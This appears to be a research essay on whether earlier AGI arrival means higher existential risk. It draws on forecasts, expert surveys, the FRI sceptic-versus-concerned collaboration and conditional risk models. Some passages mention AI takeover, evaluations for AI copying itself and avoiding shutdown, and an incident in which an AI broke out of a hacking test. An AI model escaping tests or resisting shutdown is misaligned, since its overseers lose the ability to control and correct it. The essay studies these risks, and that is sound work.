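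The same confusion can run the other way and make waiting look less useful than it is. Kokotajlo noticed this after answering Lifland's questions, because his numbers for the two latest periods were higher than he had expected. He had often said that humanity would probably be OK if Cotra and Christiano were right about timelines, which they thought were longer than he did. But for him, supposing that AGI arrives in 2042 didn't mean supposing that they were right. He expected AGI much sooner, so some of the worlds in which it arrived that late were strange. In his example, a frightening AI accident in 2025 leads to a ban that holds for 15 years, until North Korea builds AGI. By then AGI would be cheaper to build, the overhang would be larger and takeoff would be faster.

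Two people can agree about how dangerous each kind of world is and still draw different curves of risk by arrival date. Suppose the risk is 30% if AGI arrives in 2042 because it was hard to build, and 70% if it arrives then because a ban broke down. Someone who expects AGI early might give each scenario a 5% chance. If AGI does arrive in 2042, the two scenarios are equally likely for that person, and the risk is 50%. Someone who expects AGI around 2042 anyway might give the first scenario a 50% chance and the second 5%, which makes the risk for the same year about 34%. Kokotajlo said that with Cotra's timelines his overall risk would have been below 50%, though he himself gave 50% for both of the late periods.

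This is also a reason to be careful with the worked example above, which combines Lifland's curve with timelines he didn't hold. If he had expected AGI much earlier, a late arrival would have surprised him more, and he might have assigned it a different risk. The example shows how sensitive the sum is to the slope, but not what Lifland would believe if his timelines were different.

A better way to estimate the effect of a delay would be to ask forecasters how much the risk would change if AGI were technically possible in 2028 but an international agreement held it back until 2038. The answer would depend on whether the agreement covered chips, who might break it and what safety researchers did in the meantime. None of the forecasters here were asked this question.

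### Why nobody can check the slope

Because AGI can arrive for the first time only once, most estimates of risk by arrival date can never be tested. If it arrives in 2034, there will be a single yes-or-no outcome to compare with the estimate for the 2030s, and nothing to compare with the estimates for other periods. Nobody will be able to observe the difference between the risk in 2028 and the risk in 2050. The only guide to a forecaster's reliability is therefore their record on other questions. Dickens cites a literature review that found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. He also cites an analysis in which Metaculus predictions became less accurate as the period got longer.

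*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises a more basic objection. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but AI has no comparable group of cases, so estimates of its risk rest on intuition. This is a good reason to distrust the exact probabilities. It is a weaker reason to distrust forecasts of whether later arrival raises or lowers the risk, because people can debate that one mechanism at a time, though they can't confirm the answer with data either.

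Forecasting platforms normally deal with bad guesses by scoring them, and that fails here. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk of extinction is 30% and pays a penalty equal to the square of their error. If they announce a probability *q*, their average penalty is

**0.3 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.7 × *q*²**

which is lowest when *q* is 0.3, so honesty pays. But nobody is left to pay the first penalty if everyone is dead. Only 0.7 × *q*² remains, and the best answer is always zero. Metaculus uses a different scoring rule, but it has the same problem. Dickens repeats a list of worries from a forecaster called Linch, who says that some people have joked about betting low for this reason. Linch also thinks one of his own comments may have moved the community's estimates by about 10%.

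The incentive to forecast accurately is a little stronger for existential catastrophes that leave survivors, who could in principle score the forecasts. In practice, Metaculus doesn't plan to resolve its question about arrival dates until January 2125, when very few of today's forecasters will be alive. That date could also make forecasts of risk slightly higher for earlier arrivals. If forecasters count only catastrophes that happen before the question resolves, an AGI built in 2028 has 97 years to cause one, compared with 35 for an AGI built in 2090.

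Other questions on the same site suggest much less danger. On *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (Aldred, 2024), forecasters gave 2% in October 2025, and 168 forecasters gave 1% in 2026. These figures don't strictly contradict the 50% for an arrival in the late 2020s, because an AI could take permanent control without killing everyone, or could kill them after ten years. But Dickens also found a forecast of 0.3% for human extinction before 2100, while the Metaculus curve gives an overall risk of 22% on the late timeline above. For both to be right, only about one in seventy of those catastrophes could involve extinction by 2100. It seems more likely that different people answered the two questions, or that the same people didn't compare their answers.

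Lifland's thread didn't define AGI. He told a reader that he didn't think misaligned AGI always leads to catastrophe. He thought people would very likely have to solve alignment at some point, but he wasn't confident that the first misaligned AGI would be enough to cause a catastrophe, especially on a weak definition of AGI. On such a definition, the dangerous systems may come some years after the AGI date in the forecast.

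On Metaculus, the choice of definition can move the arrival of AGI from one period to the next. At one point in 2026, the median date was September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for a "general" one, with more than 1,700 people forecasting each. Someone who accepted both medians and looked up the risk for each date on the Metaculus curve would find 50% for the first and 28% for the second, while expecting the same future in both cases.

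## Surveys and structured debates on how the two views go together

If people believe that early AGI is more dangerous than late AGI, those who expect it early should give higher estimates of overall risk than those who expect it late. Researchers can test this by asking the same people when they expect AGI and how risky they think it is.

### The 2026 summit survey

The Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for people who lead work on AI and other threats to humanity's survival, surveyed its attendees in February 2026. It asked them for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone had put it to work. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to have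 their answers published.

The median risk was 25% and the median date was 2033. The dates were close together, with half of them between 2031 and 2036 and none after 2045. The risks ran from 5% to 95%, with half between 14% and 50%.

Attendees who gave earlier dates showed only a weak tendency to give higher risks. The correlation was −0.25, which means that a straight-line relationship with date accounts for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (the square of the correlation). With so few attendees, this could be chance, since an approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.48 to 0.01 and so includes zero.

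A weak correlation doesn't mean that the date makes little difference to each person's estimate. If the dates roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 3.7 years, and the standard deviation of the risks was 24.2 percentage points. A correlation of −0.25 then works out as

**−0.25 × 24.2 ÷ 3.7 ≈ −1.6 percentage points of risk per year**

so on average someone with a date of 2038 would give a risk about eight points lower than someone with a date of 2033. That is close to the nine-point difference that the readers of Lifland's forecasting thread reported between arrival in the late 2020s and arrival in the 2030s. The correlation is weak because people who agree about the date still disagree enormously about the risk. Knowing everyone's date would shrink the typical spread of the risks only from about 24 points to 23.

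Attendees also read the questions differently, which would hide part of any real relationship. The risk question didn't mention AI, and one respondent thought mostly of disasters such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. A third put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely and not necessarily bad. Several said that including physical jobs had made their date estimates later, in one case by one to three years.

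The 2100 deadline probably adds a little to the correlation too. A reader of the results pointed out that in January 2026 Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165, so both left more than a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2100.

### Who was invited

Several readers objected that the organisers had surveyed too narrow a group to call leaders of the field. One said the summit mostly drew people who shared the outlook of a few connected organisations, and guessed that they represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk. Another listed five groups with distinct views, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented. An organiser agreed that an event about existential risk selects for people with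 a certain outlook, but thought the attendees still disagreed widely.

This selection affects the correlation as well as the averages. Another reader noted that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to make a career of AI safety. The people least likely to join the field are those who both expect AGI late and think it fairly safe, because they have neither reason to worry. The hypothetical example below starts with 100 people and removes four-fifths of those who expect AGI late and think the risk is low.

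| | Give a high risk | Give a low risk | Share giving a high risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone who expects AGI early | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| Everyone who expects AGI late | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| In the field, expecting AGI early | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| In the field, expecting AGI late | 15 | 7 | 68% |

In the whole population, people who expect AGI early are more than twice as likely as others to give a high estimate of its risk. Among those who work in the field, this relationship almost disappears, even though nobody has changed their mind. The link between expecting AGI early and thinking it dangerous could therefore be much stronger among people in general than it was at the summit.

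Selection can also work in the other direction. If the attendees came from two social circles, one that expected AGI soon and feared it and one that did neither, their answers would correlate even if none of them had thought about how the date affects the danger.

Attendees with earlier and later AI timelines differed more clearly over funding priorities. The organisers asked whether various problems should get less or more of the field's resources, on a scale from −2 to +2. The average was +0.78 for people using AI to seize power and −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI. Attendees with dates up to 2032 leaned toward giving misaligned takeover more resources, and those with later dates leaned substantially toward giving it less.

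One explanation is that people who expect transformative AI later think alignment researchers will have enough time. But someone could give alignment a lower priority and still think misaligned AI very dangerous, if they believe that work on it already gets more than its share of the money. One reader also pointed out that the question was ambiguous. Some respondents may have imagined the whole field growing and voted for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget and had to vote against something.

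### One pessimism or several beliefs

People's AI timelines and risk estimates could be correlated because people reason about how one affects the other, or because both reflect a general mood about AI. In *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Jeffrey Heninger (2022) suspects that many people first decide how gloomy they are about AI and then answer every specific question to match.

Heninger got the idea from a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage and had little confidence in current efforts to prevent it were more opposed to geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet). He found this backwards, because people who think the current plan is failing should be more willing to consider alternatives. He guessed that each expert had a general level of pessimism about the climate and applied it to geoengineering too.

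Readers offered other explanations for the climate result. An expert who thinks governments should cut emissions may worry that geoengineering would weaken the case for cuts, and may cite the expected damage as a reason to make them. An expert can also oppose geoengineering while believing it would work. So the example that prompted Heninger's suspicion may not support it.

For AI, he lists nine questions and has a vague impression that people's answers to them go together. They include how soon AGI will arrive, how abrupt takeoff will be, how hard it is to teach an AI human values, and how hard it would be to enforce good rules on AI research. He expects some pairs to be related for good reasons, but he would be surprised if all nine were related, and would then suspect a general factor of doom.

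He admits he has no good evidence, but he did check three pairs of questions in the 2022 edition of a large survey of machine-learning researchers and saw no correlation in any of them. Only one pair covered both risk and timing. It compared the probability of extinction through loss of control with the probability of human-level AI within ten years. He seems to have judged the pairs by eye, so he could easily have missed a weak relationship like the one at the summit. The researchers as a group also expected human-level AI around 2060, so most of them probably gave it a small chance within ten years, leaving little variation in their answers to correlate with their estimates of risk.

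Heninger wasn't sure whether the researchers had thought about each question carefully or hadn't thought about any of them enough to have a consistent view. A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), supports the second explanation. It found that many AI experts are highly skilled at machine learning but have had limited exposure to basic AI safety ideas. People who have never considered whether an early arrival would be more dangerous have no reason to make their answers about timing and danger consistent.

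Kokotajlo replied to Heninger that timelines, takeoff speeds and risk estimates *ought* to be heavily correlated, since early arrival and fast takeoff both leave people less time. He was surprised that the correlation wasn't stronger, and thought a strong one would show that people had understood the problem.

So a correlation between date and danger can't by itself show whether people's views come from a mood or from a model of how AI will develop. Another reader suggested looking instead at views that such a model wouldn't explain. Suppose someone believes that current research will lead to AGI by default and with little warning. That belief explains early dates, fast takeoff, and doubts about getting alignment right at the first attempt or coordinating in time. It doesn't explain why the same people often think that governments and companies would be unable to coordinate however long they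 had, or that hardly anything short of a superintelligence could steer the world. Someone replied, agreeing that views like these should be only mildly related to dates and takeoff speeds, and that someone should test how strongly they are related in practice.

Heninger proposes a survey of AI safety researchers with many questions of this kind. If the dates they forecast predicted their opinion of legislatures about as well as their opinion of takeoff speed, his suspicion would look right. The summit results don't settle it, since they relate dates only to risk and spending priorities. But dates accounted for only 6% of the variation in attendees' answers about risk, so a single strong mood probably didn't drive both answers in that group.

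He cites the Covid pandemic as a reason to treat such questions separately, since a single level of pessimism would have been wrong about either vaccines or public health agencies. He had been too pessimistic about vaccines, one of which took only two days to design, and not pessimistic enough about the agencies, which followed political considerations more readily than he expected.

### Dates and risks among AI researchers since 2016

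Another way to look for a link is to see whether risk estimates rise as forecast dates come closer. Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. It released the latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the events that now dominate the debate.

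The date in the table is the year by which the researchers together give a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Answers collected | Respondents | Date for high-level machine intelligence | Median risk of an extinction-level outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
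| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The dates and the 2024 risk figure come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the latest edition. The wording of the risk question has varied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents in 2016 estimated the chance that the long-run effect would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The 2024 figure is the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023, the median answer was 5% for both versions.

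The forecast dates and the risk estimates didn't move together. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out, the forecast date moved earlier by twelve years and the median risk estimate didn't change. Over the next fourteen months, the date moved earlier by only five years, but the median risk estimate doubled.

Concern probably grew, but by much less than the doubling of the median suggests. People answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few people change their minds. In the 2024 edition, according to Portfolio, 51% of respondents gave a risk of at least 10% across three versions of the question, so the median only just reached 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the share in the 2023 edition was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording.

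The flat risk estimate in 2023 isn't strong evidence that dates are irrelevant to risk either. Metaculus estimates of risk by arrival period imply that AGI is about as dangerous after 2060 as in the 2040s and 50s. Someone who agreed and moved their date from 2059 to 2047 would hardly change their overall risk estimate. Even a researcher who thought the earlier date made catastrophe a tenth more likely would only go from 5% to 5.5%, and would probably still write down 5%.

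Comparing editions also can't show whether the *same people* who brought their dates forward became more worried, because AI Impacts invites recently published researchers and so reaches a different mix each time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that questioned some of the 2016 respondents again, to its authors' knowledge the first to do so for forecasts of AI progress. That method could show whether the two changes go together, but forecasts had barely moved by 2019. The newly contacted researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2060, almost the same as in 2016. Surveying the 2022 respondents again now would be much more informative.

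### How much to trust the dates

The forecast dates are less reliable than they look. Each respondent gives only three points on a timeline, such as a 10% chance within a certain number of years. An analyst then fits a curve to each person's points and combines the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. Accounts also differ by a year on the date forecast in the 2022 edition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, says that 2047 is thirteen years earlier than the 2022 result, which makes that result 2060.

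The timeline forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked when all *occupations* could be automated, rather than all tasks, the 2024 forecast was 2098 instead of 2042. The survey team isn't sure why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and question framing may explain part of it. Anyone who wants to relate the respondents' risk estimates to their timelines has to choose between two dates 56 years apart.

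This also complicates comparisons between groups. The summit's attendees gave a median date of 2033 and a median risk of 25%, while the machine-learning researchers gave 2042 and 10%. Early dates and high risks seem to go together here. But the summit defined AGI in terms of jobs, so the better comparison may be with the researchers' 2098 date, which would make the gap in dates 65 years instead of nine. Part of the gap in risk, and possibly in dates, also comes from who joins each group, because worried people are more likely to go into AI safety.

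Few of the researchers whom AI Impacts invites reply. For the 2024 edition, it wrote to 19,874 email addresses and about 10% answered. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the previous edition, a reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the invitation. Sandkühler and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. That is somewhat reassuring, but they couldn't compare response rates by views on extinction, because they don't know the views of people who didn't reply. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 edition too, since their employers now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

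Researchers' risk estimates vary much more within a single survey than the median has changed between surveys. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by Richard Hanania, reports that in December 2024 a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more, so the quartiles differ by a factor of 25. Over eight years, the median risk estimate at most doubled, while the forecast date came almost two decades closer.

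### Faster or slower

If researchers thought AI would be more dangerous if it arrived earlier, and cared about little else, most of them should want slower progress. AI Impacts asked them which global rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. That assumption removes the worry that a cautious country or company would fall behind.

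The 2023 respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better, and only about 5% chose "much slower". In December 2024, 34% wanted faster progress, 34% slower progress and 29% the current speed. The share choosing "much slower" had risen to 9%.

Someone can want faster progress and still think it dangerous, because AI that arrives sooner also brings benefits such as new medicines sooner. They can also care about safety, and 72% of the 2024 respondents wanted more or much more safety research. But the even split makes it hard to claim that AI researchers in general see speed as the main source of danger.

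A small poll from October 2026 suggests that expected dates for AGI have moved a long way since then, although it used a weaker definition of AGI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had contributed to papers on AI. The poll counted as AGI any system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Two-thirds of respondents thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, including 22% who thought it was already here. Those who think AGI is already here are unlikely to believe that its arrival is itself a catastrophe. Almost half of respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, about 10% expected it to be extremely bad, and nearly 40% wanted the most advanced systems to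 develop more slowly.

### Putting sceptics and worriers together

Surveys can show how closely two views go together, but having people argue helps show why they disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists estimated and debated the risks from the main threats to humanity. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of their estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

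In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute followed this with a smaller project on AI alone, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle the matter. The Institute recruited 11 people sceptical of the danger, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned participants. Over eight weeks the two groups read background material, made forecasts and debated online and by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

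The two groups' forecasts barely moved. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their changes weren't due to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well, since each group could summarise the other's position fairly accurately. One reader did notice that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's view left out the claim that survival requires many things to go right, which the concerned group had put first in its own summary.

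The two groups agreed at least on the century in which powerful AI would arrive. The Institute defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The table gives the median forecasts and the risk they imply if powerful AI arrives by 2100.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
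| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Implied risk given powerful AI by 2100 | 0.13% | 23% |
| Severe harm of a broader kind within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force in events | 2450 | 2045 |

Each implied risk is the second row divided by the first, as with Carlsmith's estimate. Using medians makes this approximate, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. If the two groups swapped their forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive and kept their implied risks, the difference between their overall risks would grow by about half a percentage point, so timelines for this milestone explain none of the disagreement.

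A forecast for 2100 leaves out when in the century the AI arrives. If the sceptics expected it in the 2080s and the concerned group in the 2030s, the concerned group would be allowing fifty more years for something to go wrong. But even if the sceptics expected any such AI to arrive only in the last quarter of the century, timing alone would not explain why they put the risk at about one in 750.

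More recent forecasts also give little sign that superforecasters are calm about AI risk because they expect slow progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 timelines survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

### The date that did divide them

The groups disagreed about when AI will displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Both expected AI to outthink people this century, but the sceptics thought people would remain in charge for centuries afterwards.

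The Forecasting Research Institute hasn't fully explained this. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that even a very capable AI would leave a long tail of jobs that need people. They resemble Cotra's typical sceptic, who expects AGI to change the physical world slowly. Machine-learning researchers had a milder form of the same view in 2016. Their median answer gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of human-level AI, and an 80% chance that it would do so within thirty, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

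The date someone gives for displacement depends partly on how likely they think an AI takeover is, so different dates for this milestone don't show that timelines cause the disagreement about risk. AI that has become the main force in events has either taken control from people or received it from them, and the first is close to what the concerned group fears. Someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely will give a late date for displacement for that reason. The two answers may then be correlated without either explaining the other. But people could also hand over control willingly and live well, so part of the 405-year gap may reflect a real disagreement about how fast the world can change.

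The two groups' estimates of harm were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low reported well-being within the next thousand years. The concerned group placed most of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the period.

The longer period and the broader list of harms both help to close the gap, and their effects are hard to separate. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, just over two percentage points would fall before 2100. Their estimate for existential catastrophe by that date was about one-twentieth of this. So either they expected much less danger this century than later, or most of the harms they were counting were less severe than an existential catastrophe. If timing is the main reason, the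 groups disagree more about when AI becomes dangerous than about whether it does. But the broader list includes widespread misery as well as extinction, so the groups may agree less than 30% and 40% suggest.

### Questions that could narrow the gap

Participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates as much as possible. If the main disagreement were about how fast AI will improve in the next few years, some of these questions should have been very informative.

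One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The Institute expects the answer to close about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points for the median pair of participants. This average weights each possible answer by how likely the participants think it is, and a surprising answer would have a larger effect. The sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments but said they would change their minds if somebody demonstrated these abilities. The concerned group would worry less if AI improved for years and nobody found them.

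The Hugging Face incident is relevant to this question, but breaking out of a hacking test isn't the same as surviving and spreading without human help. A sceptic could reasonably count the incident as part of the demonstration they had asked for and still keep most of their doubts.

Some of the most familiar topics, including AI's near-term economic effects and progress on many of its abilities, did little to separate the groups. The most informative questions for the concerned participants were about alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems observed seeking power. A result that reassured or alarmed one group might therefore leave the other unmoved. Both groups would also learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds, so some of the disagreement may depend on whom each person trusts.

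The Institute points out that the small effect of any one question is partly to be expected. If people knew of a single question whose answer would resolve most of their disagreement, they would probably disagree less already. Others may also find better questions than these 22 people did in eight weeks.

The Institute lists four main sources of the disagreement: how long it will take AI to far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Only the first is about timing, so someone could accept the concerned group's date and still estimate a low risk because they disagree with that group about any of the other three.

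The Institute found that the two groups' views rested on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which would make both a sudden loss of human control and a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from past cases in which a more intelligent species arrived, such as when humans spread across the continents and many of the large mammals there died out. Each starting point affects views on both the date and the danger, so the two views can be correlated even if neither causes the other.

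Readers disagreed about which starting point deserves more trust. One suggested that the concerned group had to rely on long theoretical arguments because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen, while sceptics can point out that nothing like it has happened before. Another accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned group, because long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong. He took the group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records as strong evidence against its argument. Most of the project's questions resolve in 2030, which will show which group was better at forecasting the 2020s, though the Institute leaves open how much that should count when judging their forecasts for 2100.

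## Risk overall and risk given the path taken

The Forecasting Research Institute found that its sceptics and worriers disagreed partly about how well society will respond to dangerous AI. Two people who think a reckless project is equally dangerous can give very different risk estimates if one expects governments to stop it and the other expects them to do nothing.

### Four quantities

"The risk from AI" can mean any of these:

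- *Overall risk* is the chance of catastrophe across all possible futures, including those in which nobody builds superintelligence.
- *Risk given superintelligence* leaves out the futures in which nobody builds it.
- *Risk given a path* also assumes a particular way of getting there. A *path* is the course by which people develop advanced AI: who builds it, how fast, with which methods and under which safeguards.
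- *The difference between two paths* is how much more dangerous one is than the other.

The two forecasters in this invented example agree about how dangerous each path is and disagree only about which path the world will take.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that companies race to superintelligence (risk 40%) | 70% | 20% |
| Chance that countries build it slowly under an enforced agreement (risk 15%) | 20% | 40% |
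| Chance that nobody builds it (risk 0%) | 10% | 40% |
| Overall risk | 31% | 14% |
| Risk given superintelligence | 34% | 23% |
| Difference between a race and an agreement | 25 points | 25 points |

Each forecaster calculates overall risk with the same kind of sum used for arrival dates, but over paths instead of periods. The first forecaster's estimate is 0.70 × 40% + 0.20 × 15%, or 31%. That is more than twice the second forecaster's estimate, although both know the same things about how AI works.

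They also disagree about the risk given superintelligence. That figure is an average over the paths to superintelligence, so it isn't a purely technical estimate. If superintelligence is built, the first forecaster thinks it will probably come from a race, and the second thinks it will probably come from an agreement.

A very high conditional risk can go with a much lower overall risk. *P(doom|AGI) is high*, an essay from 2023, puts the chance of doom at about 90% if people build AGI, but its author is "reasonably optimistic" in the comments that people can simply stop building it. Someone who accepted the 90% figure and thought there was a 60% chance of stopping would put the overall risk at 36%. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that everyone dies is also conditional, since it begins with "if anyone builds it".

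People can easily compare mismatched figures, as a reader did in the comments on that essay. The reader asked why the essay's author hadn't been persuaded by Carlsmith and his reviewers, many of whom put the risk at 10% or less. Carlsmith's 5% is an overall figure, while the essay's 90% is conditional. Carlsmith's conditional figure is nearly 10%, so the mismatch accounts for only a little of the gap.

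### The case for an overall figure

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from each of several dangers over the next hundred years. He gives 1 in 10 for AI that doesn't share human values, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. His total for all dangers is about 1 in 6.

These figures are useful for setting priorities because they all cover the same period and kind of outcome, and all allow for society's response. If the AI figure assumed that nobody would react, while the nuclear war figure assumed continued diplomacy, AI would look worse simply because the assumptions differed.

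Ord explains that forecasts often assume business as usual, meaning that people keep giving a danger as much attention as they do today. His estimates would have been substantially higher on that assumption, but he thinks they would have overstated the chance of catastrophe, because people will probably try harder as the dangers grow. He compares humanity's situation to a game of Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects people to remove before they pull the trigger. The comparison implies a total risk of about 1 in 3 without the extra effort.

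People who can't affect the outcome also need an overall figure. For example, someone deciding how much to save for retirement has to plan for what governments will actually do, and gains little from knowing how safe the world would be under a treaty that governments won't sign.

### The case for a figure for each path

A government deciding whether to sign the treaty needs separate estimates of the risk if it signs and the risk if it doesn't. Suppose engineers say that an old bridge has a 2% chance of collapsing because they expect the council to repair it. If the council puts off the repairs because 2% seems low, the estimate will be too low.

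The same thing could happen to the second forecaster in the table. If officials read the estimate of 14%, decide it is too low to justify an agreement and let companies race, the risk rises to 40%. The estimate was honest, but it relied on officials making the agreement they rejected after reading it. The separate figures of 40% and 15% would have stayed correct whatever the officials decided.

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt published tentative estimates of the risk of AI takeover under plans that differ in how hard the world tries to prevent it. *The current bottleneck is political will not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, reports the two ends of the range. Under Plan D, which is roughly today's world, perhaps ten people inside each AI company are trying to put safety measures in place, and the estimated risk is about 45%. Under Plan A, countries make and enforce a strong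 international agreement and slow AI development, and the estimate falls to about 7%.

Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about Plan A. The same essay gives his figures for *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, as about 19% for Plan A and still about 45% for Plan D, which narrows the gap from 38 percentage points to 26. According to the essay, the 38-point reduction would require a near-ideal Plan A.

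A short description of a path can cover both good and bad versions of it. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander describes that scenario's Plan A, in which the US and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, so each has to assume that the other is hiding the rest. The agreement also has to last for more than a decade. Alexander mentions the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and New START, the US–Russian arms treaty, which expired in 2026.

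"Risk given an agreement" could therefore mean the risk if countries sign one or the risk if it holds. Suppose the risk is 7% if it holds and 45% if it collapses into a race, and that there is a 30% chance of collapse. The risk given a signed agreement is then

**0.7 × 7% + 0.3 × 45% ≈ 18%**

This happens to be close to Greenblatt's newer figure, though nothing suggests that he calculated it this way.

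The difference between two conditional risk estimates can also exaggerate how much a treaty would reduce risk. As with arrival dates, learning that the world is on a path is different from causing it to take that path. Governments that agree to Plan A would probably be taking AI unusually seriously in other ways, which would explain part of the difference in risk.

In an essay, the head of CeSIA uses Greenblatt's figures to argue that AI governance needs more people talking to politicians. The essay counts about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in the US field, and its author would prefer at least as many advocates as researchers. With Greenblatt's newer figures, raising the chance of Plan A by one percentage point would reduce overall risk by 0.26 points, but the figures don't show how much advocacy that would take. The essay cites an experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations,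 which are among the most persuasive methods known, moved people's attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. The author also warns readers about a conflict of interest, because CeSIA does this kind of advocacy.

### Multiplying the survival stories

*AI Survival Stories* combines conditional probabilities into an overall risk. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne treat four ways humanity could survive as successive layers of protection: scientific barriers, a ban, alignment, and oversight that catches dangerous systems. In their model, AI destroys humanity only if every layer fails.

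Each probability assumes that the earlier layers have failed. Someone who gives the layers a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of working gets

**0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%**

The table shows this example and the paper's other main ones. The last column is the product of only the final two chances of failure, which is the risk if people build extremely powerful AI.

| | Barriers work | Ban works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Overall risk | Risk given powerful AI |
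| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 30% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 81% |

The moderate optimist's overall risk is fairly low, at about 6%, partly because the optimist sees a 75% chance that nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI. Someone who gave the same answers about alignment and oversight but was sure such AI was coming would put the risk at 25%.

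Small disagreements about each layer multiply into huge disagreements about the overall risk. The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly describes this as a difference in the chance of *survival*, but the strong optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's.

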